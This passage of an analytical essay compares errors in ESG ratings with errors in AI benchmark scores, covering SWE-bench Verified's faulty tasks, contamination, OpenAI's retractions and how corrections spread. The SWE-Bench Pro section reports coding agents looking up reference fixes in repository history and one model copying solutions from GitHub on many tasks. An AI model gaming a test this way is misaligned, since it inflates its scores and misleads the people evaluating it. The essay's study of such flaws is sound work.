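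where the company counts as equal to itself. Suppose an industry has 20 companies and one of them does better than 9 others. Its score is (9 + 0.5)/20, or 47.5%. Refinitiv then adds 20 smaller companies, and the company does better than 15 of them. Its score rises to (24 + 0.5)/40, or about 61%, although its conduct is the same. A fund that accepts only companies with a score above 50% can now buy it.

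*Do Investors Fixate on ESG Ratings?* (Choi, Ferri and Macciocchi, 2023) found that the scores of companies already in the database rose by an average of 19.3 points around the time Refinitiv expanded it. The same companies' ratings from two other firms hardly moved. To see how funds reacted, Choi and colleagues compared 547 of these companies with 432 smaller ones that Refinitiv had just added and that already had ratings from elsewhere. They measured how ESG funds' holdings changed relative to those of other funds. ESG funds became about 1 percentage point more likely to hold a company whose score had risen because of the expansion, and ESG index funds became 3.4 points more likely. The companies had not reduced their emissions, toxic releases or legal violations.

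The comparison would give much the same results if ESG funds had moved towards large companies in 2016 for some unrelated reason. The estimated size of the effect has also changed between drafts. Altiorem's *Do investors respond to mechanical changes in ESG ratings*, a summary of a later draft, puts it at about 20% of an average probability of 1.5%, which is an increase of 0.3 percentage points, to 1.8%.

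The published version, *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?*, also found the effect among actively managed ESG funds, even though their managers are supposed to examine companies themselves. It was stronger in active funds with less money, lower fees and more companies to follow. Funds that already held a company did not buy more of it, which makes sense if they use the rating to decide which companies to include and then invest in proportion to market value.

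This use of ratings may also explain why mutual funds reacted to Refinitiv's expansion but not to the Sustainalytics switch. An index fund with a minimum score has to buy a company's shares when the company passes that minimum, even if nobody at the fund believes the score, but most mutual funds have no such rule.

A third mechanical change came in 2010, when MSCI revised the ratings it had acquired with the research firm KLD. Dumitrescu, Tarnaud and Zakriya compared companies whose ratings changed as a result with companies whose ratings stayed the same. Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets*, by one of the three, reports that upgraded companies gained 16.9% more individual shareholders in the following years. *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors*, by all three on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives an increase of about 26%. Neither article explains the difference, so the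 direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Both articles report that institutions hardly reacted.

This case is weaker evidence about wrong ratings than the other two. MSCI had replaced a common set of indicators with ones suited to each industry, which may have improved the ratings. Investors who bought shares after an upgrade could have been acting on better information.

Companies downgraded in 2010 did not lose individual shareholders, whereas Robinhood's customers sold shares after the apparent downgrades of 2019. The 2010 gains in shareholders were largest at big, well-known companies, while the 2019 price effect was weaker among S&P 500 companies. The last two findings are compatible, because a big company can gain thousands of small shareholders without any visible effect on its share price.

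### A database that changed its past

Refinitiv's database also contains ratings for past years, which researchers use to test whether highly rated companies earned better returns. The test works only if investors could see those same ratings at the time.

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared Refinitiv's ratings for 2011 to 2017 as downloaded in September 2018 and again in September 2020. The median overall score was 18% lower in the later download. An earlier version of the paper, *Rewriting History II* (2021), states that every score had changed and 87% had fallen.

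Much of this came from a new method that Refinitiv introduced in April 2020 and applied to past years. The new method gave a company 0 for any item it did not report, whereas the old one gave it 0.5, halfway between the worst and best scores.

The changes also affected the apparent link between scores and returns. In the 2018 download, companies with better environmental and social scores did not earn higher returns afterwards. The estimated coefficient was 0.001, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 0.06. In the 2020 download, the coefficient was 0.031 with a t-statistic of 2.43, which most researchers would call significant, and a score one standard deviation higher went with an extra 0.94 percentage points of return a year. Investors could not have earned this extra return by following the ratings, because the ratings in the 2020 download did not exist at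 the time.

Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive. Investors pay for ESG ratings, and ratings that seem to predict returns are easier to sell. In the new data, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get higher environmental and social scores for that year. But the earlier version of the paper allows for a more innocent explanation, that the new method included factors that happen to correlate with good returns.

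Historical scores were still changing in 2021. Between 9 February and 23 March, 86% of them changed, although the underlying data changed for only 6% of companies. Berg and colleagues attribute most of the changes to the way Refinitiv combined the data. Since the scores are relative, a correction to one company's data can also move its rivals' scores, so the gap between 86% and 6% does not prove intent. The changes do conflict with Refinitiv's assurance in March 2020 that scores would become final after about three years.

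Refinitiv called the claim of secret changes "patently false", according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. A spokesperson pointed to a press release from April 2020 and said many clients had helped plan the new method. But Berg and colleagues describe the 2020 change as announced. Their complaint about unannounced changes concerns the later ones, which the quoted statement does not address.

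By June 2021, more than 1,500 academic articles had used or mentioned this database. Nobody knows how many of their conclusions would change with the original ratings. *Rewriting History II* examined one published result, that companies with high environmental and social ratings did better in the Covid-19 crash. It found strong evidence of this pattern with the 2020 download but none with the 2018 download. However, the original researchers used a different year and a broader set of companies, and they also found the pattern with MSCI's ratings, so their conclusion may well be right.

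### From a company's figures to a fund's rating

Errors in a company's data can spread further than its rating. Refinitiv's figures for direct carbon emissions from 2011 to 2017 totalled 24.4 billion tonnes when downloaded in November 2019 and 31.0 billion tonnes when downloaded in February 2021. Between the two downloads, Refinitiv had added, deleted or changed 44% of the entries. An investor calculating a portfolio's carbon footprint could therefore get very different results depending on the download date. Part of the 27% increase may come from companies that were missing from the earlier download, so it doesn't mean that all the older figures were wrong.

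Morningstar calculates a fund's ESG score as the average of its companies' ratings, weighted by the amount invested in each. An error in one company's rating therefore changes the fund's score, just as an error in one benchmark changes a composite index. When Morningstar adopted the new Sustainalytics scale, scores fell for all the mutual funds in the study by Rzeźnik and colleagues.

Investors did not withdraw money from the funds whose scores fell most. *Sustainability or Performance*, a study of Morningstar's "globe" ratings for funds, also found no long-term effect on where people invested, because too few fund investors cared more about sustainability than about returns. So a wrong number can pass through a rating firm into a fund's score without changing what the fund's investors do. None of these studies traces a single wrong company figure through to a purchase.

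### Why raters disagree, and what random error does

Esade's article puts the average correlation between ESG ratings from different rating firms at between 0.54 and 0.61, compared with at least 0.92 for credit ratings. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) studied why the ratings from six large rating firms disagree. They sorted the firms' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) summarise the results in *ESG Ratings Management*.

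| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One firm judges working conditions by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One firm counts political lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both count water use, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

A company's rating also depends on which companies it is compared with. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) points out that raters judge companies against others in the same industry but define industries differently. A company that makes both chemicals and cosmetics might look clean compared with chemical producers but dirty compared with cosmetics brands.

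If part of this disagreement is random error, studies that use a single firm's ratings will underestimate the effect of ESG conduct. Let a rating R be the sum of a company's true quality T and a random error N. Suppose an outcome y, such as the company's return, depends on true quality:

y = α + βT + ε.

A researcher who can see only R will estimate the slope as cov(R, y)/var(R). If N has nothing to do with T or ε, this equals

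β × var(T) / (var(T) + var(N)).

The fraction is below 1 when there is noise, so the estimate is too close to zero. Suppose each point of true quality adds 0.10 percentage points to a company's annual return, and both the true scores and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The fraction is 100/(100 + 100), and the researcher finds an effect of 0.05 points. Averaging the ratings of four firms with independent errors would cut the variance of the error from 100 to 25. The fraction would then be 100/125, and the estimate would rise to 0.08.

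A second rating can also remove the bias altogether. If two firms measure the same quality with unrelated errors, their ratings have only T in common, so cov(R₁, R₂) equals var(T). Since cov(R₂, y) equals β × var(T), dividing it by cov(R₁, R₂) gives β. This is called the instrumental variable method. In slides on later work with Kölbel, Pavlova and Rigobon, Berg compares "instrumented" ratings with the original ones to deal with noise.

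If two firms' ratings have equally large errors, their correlation is the same fraction, var(T)/(var(T) + var(N)). A correlation of 0.54 would then mean that estimates based on one firm's ratings are about half as large as they should be. This is a rough guide at best, because differences in scope and weights come from different ideas of what ESG means, not random error, and firms that rely on the same company reports will share some mistakes.

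The formula also fails when rating errors are correlated with the outcome. If companies with good returns tend to get ratings that are too high, the slope becomes (β × var(T) + cov(N, ε))/(var(T) + var(N)), which can be well above zero even if β is zero. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner fear this happened in Refinitiv's revised data.

The same arithmetic applies to AI benchmarks. On the 200-question test, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, true differences account for 225/(225 + 12), or 95%, of the variance in measured scores, so noise has little effect. Among leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, the share is 50%. A researcher who compared the leading models' scores with their usefulness at work would find a relationship about half as strong as the real one.

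Studies of how people react to a published number do not need to correct for its error, because people saw the number with the error included. The studies of mechanical changes therefore need no correction, provided the researchers used the ratings that investors saw.

### Companies that manage their ratings

Rated companies also react to the rating rules. Before October 2019, a Sustainalytics rating was a weighted sum of scores on dozens of criteria, and Sustainalytics sometimes changed the weights. Using monthly data from 2009 to 2019, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that when a criterion's weight rose by 1 percentage point, companies' scores on that criterion rose in the same month by about 14% of a typical change.

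A company can hardly clean up a factory within a month. Consistent with this, the part of the scores that moved with the weights did not predict fewer damaging news reports, and there was little evidence that it predicted lower toxic releases over the next two years. The weights' effect on scores was largest for criteria that measure preparedness, many of which a company can satisfy by writing a policy. It was also stronger at companies with more ESG-minded investors or more revenue from Europe.

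Cornaggia and Cornaggia think that companies influenced Sustainalytics, which sends each company a draft and asks for comments, but they did not observe any of these conversations. Sustainalytics may sometimes have changed how it measured a criterion when it changed the weight, and scores did become more volatile at those times. But scores mostly rose, and a new way of measuring should lower them about as often as it raises them.

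A change in the rating rules can also bring some improvement. Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, looked at companies that lost many points when Refinitiv began to penalise missing information. These companies began publishing sustainability reports, set up committees and answered surveys, and their ratings from other firms also improved. There are signs that the trend had started before Refinitiv's change, so the new rule may not explain all of the improvement. More reporting makes conduct easier to check, but it doesn't mean that conduct has improved.

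Some mutual funds seem to adjust their holdings before disclosing them in order to get a better sustainability rating. Funds in the United States disclose what they hold at the end of each quarter. In *Do Sustainability Ratings Induce ESG Window-Dressing by Mutual Funds?*, Chen, Chen and You compared the returns those holdings would have earned with the funds' actual returns. After Morningstar began to rate funds for sustainability, the returns on the disclosed holdings looked more like those of highly rated companies than the funds' actual returns did. This gap grew more in funds close to a rating threshold, which had the most to gain. Meta did something closely similar on Chatbot Arena, where the "experimental" model it entered differed from the one customers got.

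### Which findings carry over to AI scores?

ESG ratings and AI scores have similar weaknesses. Rating firms depend on what companies report about themselves, much as many leaderboards depend on what developers report. Ratings and scores both combine many measurements into one number, and many of the people who use them never look at those measurements.

The finding about thresholds probably carries over best to AI benchmarks. A small error matters only near the minimum score, whether a fund is screening companies or a buyer is screening AI models. ESG funds used ratings to decide which companies to admit, not how much of each to buy. The technology chiefs who described benchmarks as a first filter seem to use them similarly.

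Buyers with less time and money also seem likely to rely more on a published score. Active ESG funds with fewer resources did so, and private investors reacted to mechanical changes that institutions mostly ignored. A large company with its own test questions is more like the institutions, while a small firm that picks a model from a leaderboard is closer to Robinhood's customers, except that it will soon use the model itself.

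Careless readers could misread an AI score just as investors misread the new Sustainalytics scale, because a lower number is better for error rates and pretraining loss but worse on most benchmarks. The investors' mistake in 2019 suggests that a published explanation will not reach everyone who sees the number.

Developers may also respond to an index as companies responded to Sustainalytics. If the maker of an index gives one benchmark more weight, developers have a reason to concentrate on it. A quick rise in scores on that benchmark, with no gain on other tests of the same ability, would resemble the pattern Cornaggia and Cornaggia found.

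These effect sizes cannot be used to estimate how many customers an AI developer gains from a few extra points on a benchmark, because the 1% monthly loss is in share prices and the 16.9% figure is about shareholders.

There is also no reason to expect a wrong AI score to lose its influence within five months. Short sellers and institutions can make money by trading against a mistake in the stock market, but nobody can short a benchmark score. Rival developers can rarely prove that a score is inflated, and a researcher who finds a leak gets little more than credit.

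Investors can compare several firms' ratings of the same company, while most AI scores have only one source. In 2019 a second rating was associated with a smaller mistake, so users of AI scores usually lack a protection that many investors had. But ESG raters disagree partly because there is no agreed definition of good conduct, whereas a mathematics problem normally has a right answer. Rerunning a benchmark can therefore settle more than a second ESG rating can, as long as the questions are sound and have not leaked. The shares of 56%, 38% and 6% describe a kind of disagreement that hardly arises over a single benchmark, though it does arise between indexes that include different tests.

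The greatest advantage AI buyers have over investors is that they can test at least the models on their shortlist before buying. Investors can't try out a company's labour practices before buying its shares, although they can partly check its ESG rating against some public records, such as those on emissions and workplace injuries.

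## Does a correction reach the places that repeated the score?

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it helped create in 2024. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July. The press covered both announcements, but much of the coverage misreported the correction. Some testing organisations marked or dropped the two benchmarks, while other pages, including Verified's own website, kept describing Verified as reliable.

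### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench tasks come from real problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets a report and the project's code from before a programmer fixed the problem, and has to write its own fix. Software then runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. The first group failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. The second group passed both before and after, and checks whether the model's change breaks anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

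Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that programmers mostly wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, so other working fixes can fail them. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentions that name. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

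OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to exclude such tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 faulty. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which they considered relatively low. They were more worried about contamination, because the code, problem reports and fixes were public, and half the reports dated from 2020 or earlier.

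### What OpenAI found in February

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the task description did not mention. The remaining 7 had other problems.

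The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and a task with an unfair test is likely to be among them. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but the full share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu's study covers all 500 tasks. Two AI models compared each task's description with its tests, and both flagged the tests as too strict in 117 cases, or 23%. On tasks that people had already classified, the pair caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. If the true share of bad tasks is s, the pair should flag a share of 0.89s + 0.04(1 − s). Setting this equal to the observed 0.234 gives s ≈ 0.23, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. This estimate optimistically assumes that the models do as well on borderline tasks as on the clear ones in the trial.

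OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on each task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that its prompts did not reveal too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini supplied the correct line numbers when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could reproduce material from, so the experiment shows that all three had been exposed to test material but not how much this raised their scores.

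*BenchChecker* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much contamination raises scores. When the researchers removed the tasks they considered contaminated, the scores of the ten best systems on Verified fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would turn 80% into about 71%. Overly strict tests lower scores instead. Aggarwal and Hu had an AI loosen the tests it considered too strict, and 61% of the rejected fixes they regraded then passed. Counting those as correct would raise the leading systems' scores by up to 12 percentage points, which would turn 80% into 92%. Some of that gain probably comes from tests that had become too easy, because 29% of rejected fixes also passed when the AI had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged as too strict.

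OpenAI therefore had good reasons to withdraw the benchmark but no corrected scores to replace the old ones. According to Ganhotra, it did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks either. With those verdicts, a leaderboard could at least have recalculated its scores without the 82 faulty tasks.

Later results cast some doubt on how bad those tasks were. OpenAI had called them "extremely difficult or impossible", but *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the best score on Verified had reached 97% by September. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the names and formats that the tests required. Aggarwal and Hu found a few tasks that fit the second explanation, where the tests required an arbitrary choice and nearly all the leading systems happened to make it.

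### How the 59.4% figure changed on the way

A web search turns up 13 articles, guides and papers that restate OpenAI's figure. They are not a random sample, but they show how a correction can go wrong.

Two of them applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" were flawed, which would be 297 tasks, more than three times as many as OpenAI had found. The online field guide Theory Delta likewise wrote "59.4% of test cases found flawed".

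Four others, one of them a reprint, made it unclear what the percentage referred to. The headline of Moen (2026), *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed*, could mean 59% of all the tests that models had failed. The article itself correctly describes the 138 tasks, but headlines reach more people than articles do. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reprinted Moen's article the next day under the same headline, and in late July the blog post *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026) used almost the same phrase. Morelli's *OpenAI just retired SWE-bench Verified* changed the claim to "60% of remaining problems are unsolvable".

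The other seven applied the figure only to the audited or hardest tasks, though three made a different mistake. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated'* (2026) said that GPT-5.2 had failed the tasks, when it was o3. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* dated the February announcement to 27 April and added that "wrong fixes pass". CodeSOTA reversed the finding by saying that the tests "wouldn't actually catch the intended bug", which implies that the faulty tests had inflated scores. OpenAI had found that they lowered scores.

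That leaves four accurate restatements: *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, *Beyond Passing Tests*, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) and CodingFleet's *SWE-Bench Pro Explained*. Most of the errors probably did little harm, since a reader of any of the 13 would learn that OpenAI no longer trusted the benchmark. The errors matter more to someone trying to adjust an old score, who would adjust it by too much or in the wrong direction.

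Moen's article also gives a new wrong score, 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS lists Anthropic's own figure as 53.4% and measured 56.7% itself. A score near 79% would be normal for SWE-Bench Verified, so this looks like the same mix-up of the two benchmarks that gave GPT-5.3 Codex an extra 21 points on some leaderboards.

### The replacement lasted five months

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks and covers more programming languages than Verified. OpenAI recommended it in February, describing it as imperfect but less contaminated because no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. CodingFleet introduced it as the new standard for AI coding. CAIS moved its dashboard to Pro, and in May the first version of Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index included a test based on it.

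Some of these users soon found that the test environment contained the project's full history, including the fix. CAIS saw agents look up the fix. It hid the history, blocked GitHub and shared its repairs, but warned that the official version might still be vulnerable. In late May Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, reported the same problem, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

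Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index in mid-June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the switch raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Codex had scored 31 on Pro. If the index was a simple average of three tests, as it is now, the 11-point rise means that Codex scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on Pro, or roughly 64.

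OpenAI's retraction followed on 8 July, the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers reviewing the same tasks judged 249 broken. OpenAI summarised this as about 30% of the public tasks and did not name a replacement benchmark. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the filter may have missed some broken ones.

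| Source and benchmark | Tasks examined closely | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | 500 | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | 731 | 258 | 35% |

The rows use different definitions of a fault. Aggarwal and Hu counted only tests that are too strict, while OpenAI's audit of Pro also counted tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

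OpenAI had something to gain from Pro's decline, because Codex had done so badly on Artificial Analysis' version. But Scale AI, which had an interest in defending its benchmark, also found a lot to repair. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) described a new version with 642 tasks. 23 engineers had spent 404 hours on it. They had discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, together 66% of the original tasks.

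That 66% is even easier to misread than the 59.4%, because it is not the share of broken tasks. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was an edit to the grading software or test environment, or a note about the environment in the instructions. Another 15 had their instructions reworded although there was no fault to correct.

Dan and colleagues also report that one leading model used the loophole to copy reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark, so this model's score on the original version could have been almost 16 points too high, although strict tests were also rejecting some correct fixes.

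### Who changed their pages?

Organisations that run the tests themselves responded best. The evaluation company vals.ai archived Verified as saturated, meaning the top scores were too high to tell models apart. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* includes a dated list of changes, which shows that the index dropped the Pro test in June and DeepSWE in October. The list gives no reason for either removal. It also doesn't help someone who wrote down Codex's 65 points in May without the version number. That person may now compare the score with those from an index made up entirely of different tests or versions.

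Epoch AI added a "Flawed" label to its page about Verified, but the text below still gives its earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty. The 82 faulty tasks found in OpenAI's audit already make up more than 10%. Despite the label's warning, someone looking for a number to quote will find the old estimate.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their scores but added notes about memorisation. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April marked the model's Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". OpenAI was still recommending Pro at the time. Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version as possibly memorised. Adding these notes is more honest than publishing the scores alone, but they are easily lost when someone copies the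 table, as happened with Cursor's warning about its leaked code.

Several pages closer to the source carried no such caution. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) still opened by saying that the benchmark "more reliably evaluates" models, and the update notice near the top dated from February 2025. OpenAI could have added a link to its own audit there. That same month, the SWE-bench website described Verified as a set of tasks "for reliable evaluation". A database kept by Stanford's AIMS lab lists the benchmark as not saturated.

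Old scores can also survive in teaching material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) says the best agents solve about 50% of Verified and dates this figure to 2024–2025. One model had already scored 77.2% by October 2025, so the error makes AI look weaker than it was.

Researchers continue to use both benchmarks, sometimes for good reason. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) uses 60 tasks from Pro and the same 50 tasks from Verified as an earlier study, which makes the two studies easier to compare. If a faulty test affects two versions of an agent in the same way, the comparison may still show which version is better. But the paper's description of the two benchmarks mentions neither of OpenAI's audits.

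### What happens to retracted research

Science has a more formal way to withdraw a result. The journal publishes a retraction notice, and databases are supposed to mark the article. Researchers have measured how well this works, but nobody has done the same for corrections to benchmark scores.

*Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared biomedical articles retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar articles that were not retracted. Retraction caused a sharp and lasting fall in citations, so many researchers do learn that an article has been retracted.

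Researchers who cite a paper after its retraction rarely mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) found that only 722 (5.4%) of 13,252 passages citing retracted biomedical papers after the retraction acknowledged it. Some researchers may have finished writing before the notice appeared, but that cannot explain citations many years later. Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a clinical trial report on omega-3 fatty acids, retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations they could read in context, 107 did not mention the retraction.

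A claim can also spread despite contrary evidence when nothing has been retracted. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined 242 papers on the claim that the protein β-amyloid is made in, and injures, the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease. The papers contained 675 citations about the claim. Of the citations to original data, 94% went to four papers with supporting data, and the rest went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim. Authors with no data of their own repeated the claim, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. The study covers one claim, so it shows how such distortion works but not how common it is.

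Chatbots have repeated retracted findings too. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini 30 times to assess each of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or similar problem. They then asked ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of the answers were positive.

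The model had probably learned the papers and the notices as separate texts, if its training data included the notices at all. A search tool can do better if its makers give it a list of retractions. In 2025 MIT Technology Review asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted medical papers. One, Consensus, cited 18 of the papers without a warning. After the company added retraction data, Consensus cited five. All these systems are old by now, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the improvement at Consensus came from better records, not a more capable model.

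### Why the old number stays

A copied score usually doesn't update when the page it came from changes. When OpenAI withdraws its support for a benchmark, the leaderboards, slides and articles that already contain the scores stay the same until someone notices the correction and edits each of them.

The chance that a correction reaches a page falls quickly along a chain of copies. Suppose half of the people who copied a score later see a correction on the page they used and update their own. A page copied straight from the developer's has a 50% chance of being corrected, and a page four copies away has a chance of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all four people had linked to the developer's page and checked it directly, each of their pages would have the same 50% chance.

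Usually, nobody is also responsible for making the change. A news article records what was known that day, and its reporter has moved on to other stories. OpenAI can't edit the SWE-bench website, and the people who run it may not agree that the benchmark should be withdrawn. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria and a framework for formally withdrawing benchmarks, much as journals retract papers. Under this framework, withdrawal means that a benchmark should not be trusted "for a particular context". That would suit SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI objected to using it for the strongest models.

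A correction is harder to apply when it doesn't include a new number. The person who typed 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 could replace it with 68.8%. Someone who maintains a table of Verified scores learned in February only that the scores were unreliable, and could delete the column, add a note or leave it alone, which takes no work. The Soofi consortium's quick revision was easier partly because the consortium could remove one benchmark and recalculate its own averages.

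People can keep repeating a claim based on a score after they have forgotten the score. A company that chose a coding assistant for its score on Verified may remember only that the model was "the best at coding". Nobody reading that phrase could tell which test to look up, and a search for the benchmark's name would not find it. The search would at least find an article that had printed the score, and a careful reader could then compare the article's date with that of OpenAI's audit.

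## When is the conclusion right although the score is wrong?

An inflated score that nobody corrects may do little harm to someone who only wants to know which model is better. If every model's score is 8 points too high, the best model still comes first. The Soofi consortium made a similar argument, pointing out that its model kept its rank without GPQA. This reasoning is sound for rough comparisons but much weaker for close ones, and it doesn't help anyone who needs an accurate score.

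### Why rankings can outlast scores

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) investigates why benchmarks have worked at all. Moritz Hardt outlines the argument in an essay on the website of his employer, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test questions away, because if they keep checking their models against the same test, they may fit the models to it. Machine learning researchers instead put their tests online and competed on them for years.

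Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine reports that he considers them broken but fixable. He defends them because models tend to rank in the same order on different datasets, even when their scores change a lot. In one experiment, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

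Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested the idea more directly. They collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, the original source, and paid online workers to select them under the original instructions. Then they ran models from a decade of research on both sets. The models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but their order hardly changed. The new scores closely followed a straight line:

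new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2.

A model that scores 80% on the old images would score about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scores 70% would score about 57.5%. The gap between them would grow from 10 points to 11.1.

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, so Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they chose the images that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test instead of 11.8 points lower. Both sets had correct labels, so the absolute score depended heavily on small choices in building the test. The experiment could not rule out that tuning had raised every model's score by about the same amount, since that would also leave the models' order unchanged.

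Some models did change places near the top, where scores were close. PNASNet fell from first to third on the new images and NASNet rose from fourth to first, with both scoring 72.2%. Their original scores were 82.9% for PNASNet and 82.5% for NASNet.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order can survive a harder test. Suppose a model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for the best of many tries. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's expected accuracy is

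Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every score. But for any μ and σ, the score increases with s, so the more skilled model still scores higher, apart from luck. Recht and colleagues stress that this may not be the true explanation. The explanation also leaves out leaked questions, which raise a model's score without raising its skill.

### Equal and unequal inflation

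Suppose model A has a true score of 60% on the 200-question test and model B has 64%. Suppose also that any model trained on the 40 leaked questions answers all 40 correctly.

| What went wrong | A's score | B's score | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 64% | Right |
| Both trained on the leaked questions | 68% | 71.2% | Right |
| Only B did | 60% | 71.2% | Right, but the lead is too large |
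| Only A did | 68% | 64% | Reversed |
| The test rejects a tenth of both models' right answers | 54% | 57.6% | Right |
| The test rejects a tenth of B's right answers only | 60% | 57.6% | Reversed |

The order reverses when the errors favour A by more than 4 points, the true gap.

The case in the last row can happen if B writes correct answers in a form that the grading software doesn't recognise. This fault makes the test understate B's ability, and a buyer who sees only the scores would reject the better model.

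### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

Researchers at Scale AI looked for unequal score inflation on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by building a new test in the same style (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from AI. The researchers started with 2,108 problems and discarded those where a second person got a different answer, those that failed a quality check, and some whose answers were too large to match the original test.

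The two tests were very similar. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.

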